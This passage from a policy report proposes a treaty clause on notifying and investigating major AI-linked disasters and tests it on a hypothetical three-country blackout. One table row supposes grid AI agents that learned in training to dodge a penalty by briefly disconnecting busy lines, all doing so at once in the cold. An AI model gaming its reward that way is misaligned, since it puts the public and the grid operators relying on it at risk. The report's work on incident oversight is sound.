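WHO declared an emergency over COVID-19 in January 2020 without knowing where the virus had come from, so the uncertainty about its origin didn't delay the health response. It mainly affects prevention, because governments still don't know whether stricter rules for wildlife markets or for laboratories would have done more to stop the pandemic.

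### Events of unknown origin

One reason for the confusion over COVID-19 is that no permanent body has the job of investigating an outbreak that could be natural, accidental or deliberate. WHO is strongest on natural outbreaks. The UN Secretary-General can investigate an alleged use of biological weapons if a member state asks, but asking amounts to an accusation. So a government with an unexplained epidemic must in effect guess the cause before it knows which body to ask for help.

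The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a US non-profit, has proposed a body to fill this gap. The body, described in NTI's *The Joint Assessment Mechanism* (2021), would look for the source of serious biological events of unknown origin. It would consider all possible explanations from the start, so nobody would have to accuse anyone to begin an assessment. After consulting two groups of experts, NTI favoured placing it in the UN Secretary-General's office, where it could work with other organizations. NTI argues that a quick assessment matters during an outbreak as well as afterwards, because knowing the source helps to limit the damage.

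The proposal would settle whom to call, but it would not secure access for investigators. WHO's scientists had a mandate broad enough to consider both a market and a laboratory, but they still lacked the records. A new office would have the same trouble unless states had promised access in advance.

An AI treaty needs something similar even more than biology does, because if the first sign is a blackout, energy regulators, police and cybersecurity agencies could each reasonably assume that another agency was responsible for the case.

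### A model clause

The clause below is this report's own illustration. No government or organization has proposed it. It combines parts of the systems described above and is short enough to test.

> (1) A "major event" is an event, or a series of apparently connected events, that within 90 days causes or is likely to cause at least 1,000 deaths or US$10 billion of damage, with serious effects in two or more states. (2) A party that has reasonable grounds to believe that an AI system contributed to a major event, alone or with other systems, shall notify the other parties and the secretariat within 24 hours. Specific information that points to an AI system is enough, even if another cause seems more likely, but the mere presence of an AI system is not enough. (3) The secretariat shall then appoint independent investigators to establish whether and how an AI system contributed. Every party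 shall preserve the relevant logs and model versions and give the investigators access to them. The investigators shall not decide fault or liability. (4) A notification is not an admission of fault or legal responsibility, and no party may use it as evidence of either.

The thresholds are a compromise. A thousand deaths is far below Bostrom and Cirkovic's 10 million, but states might accept foreign investigators at that level. A lower threshold would also be defensible. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) points out that China's 2025 national emergency plan lists AI security incidents beside earthquakes and infectious diseases. The paper defines an AI catastrophe as causing at least dozens of casualties or billions of dollars in damage.

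The explanation of "reasonable grounds" in paragraph 2 is necessary because the phrase sets a more demanding standard elsewhere. The chemical weapons investigators found "reasonable grounds" only after reviewing more than 15,600 files and 53 witness statements. Without the explanation, a reluctant government could claim that it needed to complete a comparable investigation before it had to warn anybody.

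Paragraph 4 has a precedent in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Zhang and colleagues note that reporting a serious incident under the code is not an admission of wrongdoing. Paragraph 4 goes further by keeping the notice out of later claims. It does not protect the facts in the notice, so a claimant could still rely on the logs.

### One power failure, four causes

Suppose the electricity fails in three neighbouring countries during an ice storm one January evening. Most homes are without power for five days, 1,800 people die, and the damage comes to $60 billion. All three grid operators use AI agents to balance supply and demand. Within three hours of the failure, engineers in one country find that the agents ordered several major lines to disconnect just before the collapse.

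That discovery could fit at least four causes.

| Cause | What happened | Where the evidence is | Question left for later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage | An intruder used stolen passwords to make the agents disconnect the lines | Login records, partly abroad | Did a state direct the intruder? |
| Software fault | After an update, the agents read kilowatts as megawatts, so the lines looked overloaded | The supplier's code and test results | Should regulators have required better testing? |
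| Unforeseen agent behaviour | In training, the agents had learned to avoid a penalty by briefly disconnecting busy lines, and in the cold they all did so at once | Training records and a preserved copy of the model | Could anyone have foreseen it? |
| Interacting trading and grid systems | Trading agents sold power across borders as prices jumped, grid agents rerouted it, and each reaction set off a larger one until lines overloaded | Records of dozens of companies | Who pays if every system worked as intended? |

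The clause applies in the same way to each case on the first night. Officials may have confirmed only thirty deaths by morning, but they can already expect the damage to pass $10 billion, and the words "likely to cause" let them act on that estimate. The agents' orders are specific information pointing to an AI system, even if the engineers think ice was the more likely cause. The government must send a notice by the next evening. Once it does, the logs and models have to stay intact and investigators can start. Meanwhile, operators in other countries can switch similar agents to manual control.

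A treaty limited to misuse would cover only the sabotage, and one that required a "malfunction" would be hard to apply to the trading case, because nothing malfunctioned.

The investigators might later find that AI mattered little. If ice would have brought down the same lines an hour later, the agents' contribution was small. The investigators might also conclude that AI contributed nothing important, if the faulty update was in ordinary control software and the agents only passed on that software's instructions. In either case, the notice would still have been correct when the government sent it.

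Sabotage would test the ban on deciding fault. Investigators could report that somebody had logged in with stolen passwords, and even that the connection came from a military network, since both are facts. They would leave others to decide whether a state was responsible. The parties could give the search for the intruder to a separate team, as OPCW members did, and let no single government veto it.

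A case involving interacting systems would take the longest to investigate. The trading companies might be in countries that the blackout did not reach, and financial secrecy laws could block access to their records. Paragraph 3 therefore applies to every party, but it would work only if governments changed their domestic law before an emergency.

### Where the clause fails

**Slow harm** never reaches the threshold. If AI-run grids caused extra short power cuts that killed 20 people a month for ten years, 2,400 people would die, but only about 60 in any 90-day period. Lengthening the period would include too much, because almost any common technology is connected with a thousand deaths over ten years. The separate monitoring suggested for gradual disempowerment would suit such harm better.

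Governments don't have to report a near miss to each other either. Suppose the same agents disconnect the same lines on a mild evening in May, and the power returns after twenty minutes. Nobody dies, so there is no duty to report, even though the same weakness could cause the January disaster. Annex 13 deals with this by also covering serious incidents, in which an accident nearly happened. An AI treaty could require a confidential report on such events within a month and reserve the 24-hour notice for major ones.

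Because paragraph 2 requires only a weak causal link, it will produce false alarms. A government might send a notice and learn three days later that ice alone was the cause. By then other countries may have switched off useful systems, and doing that in a hurry could itself cause outages. The clause should let a party correct or withdraw a notice without penalty, and should require each notice to state the government's degree of confidence. A high rate of unconfirmed alarms need not discredit the system. The OPCW's Fact-Finding Mission confirmed just over a quarter of the allegations it examined, and its work continued.

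The hardest problem to fix is a state withholding its logs. Suppose the agents ran in only one of the three countries, and the other two saw only a sudden loss of power. They could prove that their neighbour used AI, but paragraph 2 requires more than the presence of AI. The neighbour could read its own logs, withhold them and claim that it had no grounds for a notice. The clause would then work only if that government, which has the most to lose, were honest.

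One fix would be to follow NTI's approach to outbreaks. If a major event still had no established cause after a week, any affected state could ask for a preliminary assessment without having to show that AI was involved. The investigators would publish a list of the records they had requested and not received, much as WHO's scientists did. A refusal to provide records could justify further inspections, but it should not by itself be treated as proof of responsibility, since a government may be protecting an unrelated military secret.

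The treaty could also set up safeguards in advance that make logs harder to hide or rewrite. Operators of AI systems in essential services could send the secretariat a daily digital fingerprint of their logs, a short code that changes if anyone alters the original. The fingerprint would not reveal the logs' contents. If an operator later handed over edited logs, their fingerprint would not match the one the secretariat held. If it handed over nothing, investigators could still show that the records had existed on the night of the blackout.
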